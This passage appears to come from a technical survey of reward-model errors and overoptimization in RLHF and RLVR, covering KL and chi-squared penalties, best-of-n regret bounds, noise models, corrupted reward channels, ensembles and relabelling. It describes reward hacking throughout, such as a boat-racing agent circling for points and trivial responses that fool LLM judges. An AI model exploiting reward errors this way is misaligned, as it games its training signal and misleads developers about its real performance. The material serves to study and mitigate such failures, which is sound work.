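By contrast, the same paper proves that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded above. The heavy-tailed result does not apply to bounded rewards, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, because they cannot be heavy-tailed. It also shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may not find it.

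Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama model. The researchers also searched for text with an extreme score. The highest-scoring text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

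The weakness is partly specific to KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio π/π₀ and so rises little when a tiny probability grows by a huge factor. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm after averaging the ratio, and in the example it is 16 nats instead of 0.0024. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting this divergence keeps the observed reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards.

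### Why a low average error is not enough

Even bounded errors can mislead a policy if they are concentrated in a few responses. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of the starting policy's responses correctly and overrates the other 1% by one point. Its average error is 0.01 points. About 2% of random pairs contain an overrated response, so the model ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly.

A policy that produces only the overrated responses, in their original proportions, makes each of them 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-270 sampling has about the same divergence and would pick an overrated response 93% of the time if those responses have the highest scores. A KL penalty prevents the shift only if it is strong. If all other responses score the same, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward produces overrated responses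 7% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1.

A divergence of 4.6 nats over a 500-token response can look small in a training log, because many programs report the average per token, which here is 0.009. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal questions in which the observed reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged divergence by then was 0.007. If that figure covered whole responses, accuracy could have fallen by at most 6 points, so it is probably a per-token average.

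The general bound uses the density ratio. For any policy π,

E_π|r − r*| ≤ √(C(π) · E_π₀[(r − r*)²]), where C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the example, C(π) is 100 and the mean squared error is 0.01, so the bound is 1, which equals the reward model's error on the policy's responses. A reward model's average error on the starting policy's responses therefore limits the damage only for policies that do not raise any response's probability too much.

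*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this dependence is unavoidable. Regret is the gap in true reward between a good comparison policy and the policy the developer obtains. For any method that relies on the reward model and samples from π₀, there is a case with regret of at least ¼√(C · ε²), where ε² is the mean squared error and C is the limit on the comparison policy's density ratio. So a good response that π₀ rarely produces is hard to find reliably with an imperfect reward model.

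With best-of-n, regret can provably grow roughly as √(n · ε²). If all the error falls on a fraction 1/n of the responses, the error on each of them can be as large as √(n · ε²), and a sample of n contains at least one of them about 63% of the time. A larger n therefore lets selection find rarer and larger errors. On GSM8K, best-of-n with an OpenAssistant reward model first raised accuracy and then lowered it as n increased.

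In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a related theorem for reinforcement learning in general. If the training data cover every possible behaviour, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a high-regret policy. Regularizing the policy does not remove the problem.

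For a language model, a small enough average error can be unattainable. If a bad response has probability q in the data, overrating it by one point adds only q to the average error, so the average error must be below q to rule out such a mistake. The text that Kwa and colleagues found has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the Llama model. Shang and colleagues showed that errors on very improbable responses have almost no effect for a limited time, so in practice such a response is not a danger for most training runs. The danger comes from responses that are rare enough for evaluation to miss but still common enough for the policy to find.

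### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimization continues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward because human labels would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one.

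The true reward rose and then fell while the observed reward kept rising. With d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), the gain in true reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. According to the first formula, the gain disappears entirely at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

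Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same divergence. A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence without raising the true reward at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. This result may be sensitive to the training settings.

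In these experiments, the large model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred, so they did not test label noise. The true reward declined because of errors the smaller models made in learning from correct labels. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing the labels at random according to the scores, but they report only that the results were noisier.

The true decline may also be larger than measured. All the reward models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Scoring with the large model would not reveal errors it shared with the smaller ones.

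### Why true reward can fall

Noisy-label theory predicts the shrinkage in these curves. In the example with normal errors, the true reward grows almost in proportion to d, with a slope of about 0.93 instead of 1.3. Independent errors of this kind lower α and leave β near zero. Flipped labels that make the reward model less accurate should lower α in the same way.

Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of response quality could explain part of a fall in true reward, but independent errors of any distribution cannot make best-of-n worse, on average, than choosing at random. For a given error, a better response has a higher observed score and so a better chance of being selected. If the true reward drops below its starting value, the errors must therefore depend on how good the responses are.

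Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true at extreme lengths. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that error and true reward are dependent, since the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

Normally distributed errors are enough to make accuracy fall if their size depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose again that a policy is right 20% of the time, and that errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. The reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, and choosing the higher-scored of two answers raises accuracy to 26%. But the highest-scored of 100 answers is correct only about 2% of the time, because the highest scores nearly all belong to wrong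 answers with large errors.

Youden's J explains the reversal. If a developer accepts every answer that scores above a threshold, J is 0.19 at a threshold of 1, zero at 2 and −0.04 at 3. Sampling more answers works like raising the threshold, so the sign of J still indicates whether selection helps or hurts, if the developer measures J in the range of scores that selection reaches.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result that if errors are normal and their variance is largest at one level of true reward, best-of-n converges to that level as n grows. In one of their simulations, true reward fell even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether further optimization is merely useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign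 Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the true goal and gives a case in which lighter-tailed errors make the true goal fall faster.

### Measurements on newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192. The highest true reward that each model reached grew with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies that square root by only 1.4, so more data bring steeply diminishing returns.

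Their theory explains this pattern by treating the true rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the bound on the gain is close to the expected maximum of that many draws. Moving further from the starting policy than about ln(pM) nats brings no benefit in this model.

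Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by drawing them from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The peak reward still followed the same curve, with a slightly worse fit. This does not show that careless labels are harmless, because the training loss is designed for reversals that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A good fit also describes only the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

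More labels cannot remove every error either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides a policy's regret into two parts. One part comes from the limited number of labels and shrinks as more are collected. The other remains because the reward model cannot represent the preferences.

Existing reward models differ widely in how well they withstand selection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in programming. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by n = 32. Three other models lowered accuracy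 from the start, and by n = 32 it was below random selection by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B.

Independent errors cannot explain those three results. Starling-7B is apparently the same reward model whose scores looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues, so light tails did not protect it. The spread of the highest scores was a poor predictor of which combinations would benefit from a limit on n. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as directly checking the accuracy of the top-scored responses, which was a good predictor.

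An error can also disappear from an overall average but remain among responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a published method for removing a reward model's bias toward longer responses. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method cut the correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger than before for three of four recent reward models, but now favoured shorter responses. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so this bias affects its choices even though the overall correlation is close to zero.

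In mathematics, Gui and colleagues found no statistically reliable decline in accuracy up to n = 256 when four reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one of them, a Tulu 3 model, was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points. Replacing the question with a placeholder largely removed the decline, so the unfamiliar input format was probably part of the cause.

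None of these tests can rule out errors among rarer responses. An error confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change accuracy by at most 3 points at n = 32, but by up to 95 points at n = 3,000.

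## Guarantees and methods for errors under optimization pressure

Learning theorists have also proved guarantees for errors much worse than random flips, including errors that an adversary chooses. These guarantees assume a limit on the share of wrong labels in data whose distribution stays fixed. Training a policy changes that distribution, so the guarantees do not cover rewards that the policy can exploit.

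### Noise models with stronger errors

Under malicious noise, an adversary replaces each example with probability η by any input and label it likes. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the state of the learner. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

η < ε/(1 + ε).

To keep the error to 10%, a learner needs the noise rate η to be below 9.1%. The proof uses two rules that disagree about two inputs, u and w. Under the first rule, u is positive and makes up 10% of the true positive examples, and the adversary inserts w as a false positive example. Under the second rule, u and w swap roles. At η = 9.1%, the positive examples in both cases are 9.1% u, 9.1% w and 81.8% an input on which the rules agree. The negative examples also have the same distribution in both cases, so the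 learner has to guess which rule is correct, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the true positive examples.

Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can reach an error of ε by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, if the malicious noise rate η is below ε/4. Malicious noise therefore leaves an error roughly proportional to η that more data can't remove, whereas random flips below 50% only increase the amount of data needed.

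"Nasty" noise lets the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that an exhaustive search over rules still reaches an error of order η. The adversary's extra power matters only for algorithms that must run in a reasonable time, and only if the input distribution is known in advance. These algorithms may then tolerate far less nasty noise than malicious noise. The gap shrinks to a factor of about two if the algorithm ignores contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input with both labels doesn't change its result. Minimizing a symmetric loss has this property because the losses for the two labels add to a constant.

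Agnostic learning makes no assumption about where the labels come from. The learner only has to match the recorded labels almost as well as the best rule in its class. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the correct rule disagrees with that share and the learner's rule disagrees with at most slightly more than η, so the two rules differ on at most about 2η of inputs. Such a rule can be hard to find. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022), even doing slightly better than guessing is computationally hard for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

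Massart noise is milder. Each input has its own flip rate, and none exceeds a limit η below one half. Menon and colleagues showed that the best classifier remains the best under such noise, but it can be hard to find efficiently. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Gouleakis, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for halfspaces, with an error of about η. This can be far from the best possible error. If labels flip 40% of the time on 1% of inputs and never elsewhere, the best rule disagrees with 0.4% of the labels, but the algorithm is only guaranteed an error of about 40%. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, 2020) proved that efficient algorithms that use only estimated averages over the data cannot do much better in the worst case.

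### Why a limit on the share of errors is not enough

All of these guarantees measure the final error on the distribution that supplied the training data. Kearns and Li point out that a learner may therefore ignore very unlikely examples, because they "contribute a negligible amount of error".

Training can make those examples common, as it did with the trigger word "python". A verifier can start out wrong on 1% of responses, which is well within what a learner can tolerate under malicious noise, and end up wrong on nearly all of them. A noise model with η = 1% then no longer applies, and there is no guarantee for one with η close to 100%.

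The adversary is also a poor model of how the errors do harm. A verifier's errors usually exist before training starts, and nobody chose them to mislead the policy. They do harm because training searches for responses with high rewards. A useful guarantee must therefore depend on limiting that search or adding information about the responses it finds.

### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled this problem directly. An agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns the true reward of state s into the observed one:

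r(s) = C(s, r*(s)).

In a boat-racing game, an agent found that it could collect points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. This behavior earned a high observed reward, but its true reward was zero. For a language model answering a single prompt, each response can be treated as a state.

Everitt and colleagues measure regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. They first prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if any reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst agent. The argument pairs each world with another in which every true reward r* becomes 1 − r* and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its average true rewards add up to 1, so any gain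 in one world is an equal loss in the other. Moya and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that a training record cannot identify wrong acceptances.

An agent can do badly even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues consider environments in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, high rewards are common, and only two states are corrupt. If those two could be any of 1,000 states, an ordinary agent can lose 0.999 in true reward per step in the worst case, because the state with the highest observed reward may have the lowest true reward. An agent that reasons about possible corruption can do just as badly. It observes each state's reward only from that state, so it has no evidence that a high reward is false.

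Feedback from other states removes this obstacle. Suppose an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of others, and at most q states give corrupt information. The agent can find a state's true reward if it observes that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, where a majority vote is always right. Its average regret per step then falls to zero over time. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, but which can ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

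This guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. It doesn't cover a response that misleads every judge who reads it, and Everitt and colleagues say a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different assumptions. A weaker version of the idea is to score a response in more than one form. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used GRPO to train a policy on scores from a process reward model, which judges reasoning steps. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward.

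If no such feedback is available, an agent can choose at random among good options instead of taking the best one. This is called quantilization. Let |S| be the number of states. The agent selects uniformly among the states with an observed reward of at least δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and its average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

With 10,000 states, 10 of them corrupt, δ is 0.968. The assumption that high rewards are common ensures that at least 316 states qualify. Even if all 10 corrupt states are among them and have a true reward of zero, the agent picks one at most 3.2% of the time. Its average true reward is at least 0.94, so its regret is at most 0.06. The regret bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are.

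The method is harder to apply to language models because thousands of responses can use the same trick in different words, so choosing among them at random would mostly change the wording. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem for agents with many routes to one corrupt state, and therefore require the sampled strategies to earn their rewards in different states.

### Corruption budgets and coverage

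Other results show how much worse a policy must be when a limited amount of its training data is corrupted. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. In their setting, an adversary may change any share ε of the records. For a task with H steps and d features, they proved that the worst-case loss is at least of order dHε, even with unlimited data.

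The factor d appears because the adversary can concentrate its changes. Suppose a one-step task has 100 actions, each with 1% of the records. An adversary that may change 0.5% of all records can change half of the records for one action and shift that action's average reward by 0.5. With more than about 1/ε features, the guarantee disappears. A language model has far more possible responses than that, so a useful bound requires assuming that responses share a small number of features.

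The upper bounds depend on how well the data cover the task. If the data put at least weight ξ on every direction in feature space, the permanent loss is at most of order H²(σ + H)ε/ξ, where σ measures the ordinary noise in the rewards. If coverage is only partial, the learner must be pessimistic, subtracting more from an action's estimated value when it has less data about that action. The loss compared with a given good policy then grows with √(κε), where κ, in the simplest case, is the largest ratio between how often that policy takes an action and how often the data contain it.

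This kind of pessimism requires knowing ε. Suppose 1% of the records concern action A, all with a reward of 1, and the rest show an average reward of 0.5 for action B. If the data are clean, A is better. If an adversary could change 1% of the records, A's true reward might be 0. No learner can do well in both cases without being given ε. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that an online learner could try A more often. That works against an adversary that can corrupt only a limited amount of data, but not against a verifier error that recurs on every attempt.

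A corruption budget can also be stated as a total. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a bound in which total corruption ζ over n records adds a loss of order ζ/n. The corruption does not change the order of the bound as long as ζ grows no faster than √n. Ignoring constants, that allows about 100 corrupted records out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million. The theory assumes that ζ is known, but the experiments tune the corresponding setting.

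Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, extended the approach to preferences. They fit a linear reward model to the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that it explains best, alternating between selecting those comparisons and refitting the model. They then choose a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data. Their bound on the loss grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover everything, and as √ε or ε^(1/4) under two weaker coverage conditions. If 1% of comparisons are corrupt, the three bounds contain factors of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.32, each multiplied by terms that grow with the number of features and steps.

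R3M, a method from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keeps every comparison but limits its influence. It gives each label its own correction and penalizes the total size of the corrections, so that most stay at zero. If p is the model's probability for the recorded preference, an ordinary label pushes the margin up by 1 − p. With R3M's update rule the push is

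min(1 − p, λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.3, a label that the model considers only 10% likely has a push of 0.3 instead of 0.9.

If s of n labels are corrupt, the mean squared error of the learned rewards over the comparisons in the dataset is at most of order (s + m)/n, where m is the number of possible state-action pairs. This bound approaches zero with more data only if the corrupt share of labels does too. Because the bound averages over the dataset, it does not limit the error on a response that the dataset lacks and the policy later discovers. The coverage conditions above have the same limitation.

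### Pessimism and reward-model ensembles

Developers can apply pessimism to language models by training several reward models and penalizing disagreement. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the usual formula:

penalized reward = average score − γ × variance of the scores,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If five models score a response 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the variance is 2, so with γ = 0.5 the penalized reward is 2. If all five wrongly give another response a 3, it keeps that score and wins.

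The method therefore assumes that the models make different mistakes. The table shows the average true reward of the chosen response when the developer averages the models' scores. It uses the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 responses, where true rewards and errors each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of error variance common to all models | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
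|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Half | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| All | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Coste and colleagues proposed ensembles of reward models as a remedy for overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, in part because the members share errors. Judges from different companies can share weaknesses too. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which responses consisting only of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time. If both judges saw the same responses, at least 47% of those responses must have fooled both. Combining different types of model may help more. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy exploited a verifier that generates its judgement as text but not one that directly classifies responses.

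Ensembles are also expensive, because the developer has to keep several reward models in memory during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They represent each response by the vector e in the model's last layer and calculate

uncertainty = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M summarizes the vectors in the preference data and b is a constant. The uncertainty is high for responses unlike those data. Their method, AdvPO, then trains the policy against the worst reward function within the resulting confidence region. It chooses one such function for all responses together, which makes it less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately.

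The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Even when these assumptions hold, the formula measures how much similar data the reward model was trained on, not whether the labels were right. If annotators consistently preferred long answers, the data would contain many such choices, and the estimated uncertainty for long answers would be low.

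### Limiting how far the policy moves

Regularization restricts the policy instead of improving the reward. Moya and colleagues cite *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, as an example. It uses a chi-squared penalty. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting policy's responses, which equals C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the density ratio from the earlier error bound.

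The penalty has a useful property. If λ is its coefficient and r̄ the average observed reward, the best policy satisfies

π(y)/π₀(y) = 1 + [r(y) − r̄]/(2λ),

provided that the right-hand side is never negative. The true reward then changes by Cov(r, r*)/(2λ), where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses. A positive correlation between observed and true reward on those responses is therefore enough to guarantee an improvement. With a KL penalty, the ratio grows exponentially with the reward, so the result depends much more on the highest scores, where the correlation may fail.

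The two penalties also treat rare responses differently. For example, on one prompt the verifier might accept 20% of the starting policy's responses, all correct, and on another it might accept 1%, all wrong.

| Penalty | Accepted responses that start at 20% | Accepted responses that start at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | >99.9% | 99.6% |
| KL, β = 0.545 | 61% | 6% |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 6% |

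The chi-squared penalty lets the policy learn the common correct answer while holding back the rare exploit. It would hold back a rare correct answer just as much, so it slows learning on hard problems. The protection depends on keeping the original π₀. If the developer replaces π₀ with the trained policy and trains again, the exploit rises from 6% to 34%, and doing this again raises it to 100%.

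Neither penalty separates correct responses from wrong ones that receive the same reward. For a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy under either penalty keeps the starting policy's proportions among accepted responses (those with reward 1). In practice, training can change those proportions. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, wrong acceptances became more frequent under both ordinary training and gradient regularization, another restriction on the update. Only their projected correction, which uses audits, reduced wrong acceptances while increasing correct responses throughout.

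### Relabelling the current policy's outputs

A developer can also collect new labels as the policy changes. This restores the assumption that the training and test data come from the same distribution, at least for a short time.

Suppose a reward model misjudges 1% of the current policy's responses, and each round of training at most doubles the probability of any response. After one round, the reward model misjudges at most 2% of the new policy's responses. Without new labels, this upper bound doubles every round and exceeds 100% after seven. If the developer retrains the reward model each round and brings its error back to 1%, the bound stays at 2%.

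New labels also tend to reveal an exploit as it spreads. A random sample of 500 responses has a 39% chance of including an exploit that appears in 0.1% of responses, and a 99.3% chance once it appears in 1%. By then the policy may already be learning it quickly, so the rounds have to be short.

Relabelling helps only if the new labels are more accurate than the reward they correct. The audits by Moya and colleagues met this condition, and so does a correct verifier used on some steps.

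Robot-control experiments by Bukharin and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. At each stage, they sampled new behaviour from the current policy, generated preferences with simulated errors and retrained the reward model. In one type of error, the simulated annotator reversed the comparisons with the largest difference in true reward. The table gives the best policy's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over ten seeds.

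| Task | Loss | Few reversals | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 94% | 84% | 9% |
| HalfCheetah | R3M | 90% | 87% | 21% |
| Ant | Standard | 88% | 75% | 21% |
| Ant | R3M | 92% | 82% | 26% |
| Hopper | Standard | 19% | 15% | 8% |
| Hopper | R3M | 29% | 19% | 16% |

Even with fresh data, policies performed worse when many of the clearest comparisons were wrong. Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M in 27 settings, including some with other types of error, and it had a higher average return in 26 of them. However, it recovered little of the loss at the highest reversal rate, and results varied widely between seeds.

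### What each method adds to noise correction

Noise correction requires error rates and, with a single J for all prompts, changes only the size of the update. The other methods can change which responses gain probability, but each needs something beyond the noisy rewards.

| Method | Extra information or restriction | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming or R3M | A limit on the number of corrupt labels | Wrong labels that follow a common pattern |
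| Ensembles | Reward models that make different mistakes | Mistakes that all members share |
| AdvPO | Similarity to the preference data | Biases that are common in those data |
| Chi-squared penalty | A positive correlation between observed and true reward at the start, and a limit on movement | Exploits that are already common at the start |
| Quantilization | A limit on the share of corrupt options, and random choice | One exploit that appears in many forms |
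| Feedback from other states | A safe source, or a majority of uncorrupted ones | Responses that mislead every source |
| Relabelling | New labels that are more accurate | Mistakes that the new labels repeat |

Restrictions on the policy limit improvement even when the reward is right. Accurate new labels avoid this problem but are usually the most expensive option. Combining methods can reduce the cost. For example, a penalty that slows changes to the policy gives the developer more time to find an exploit with a small number of labels.

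There is little evidence for choosing between these methods in RLVR. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error. A method that works well with random flips may fail against an exploit, and one that stops a known exploit may slow learning when errors are random.
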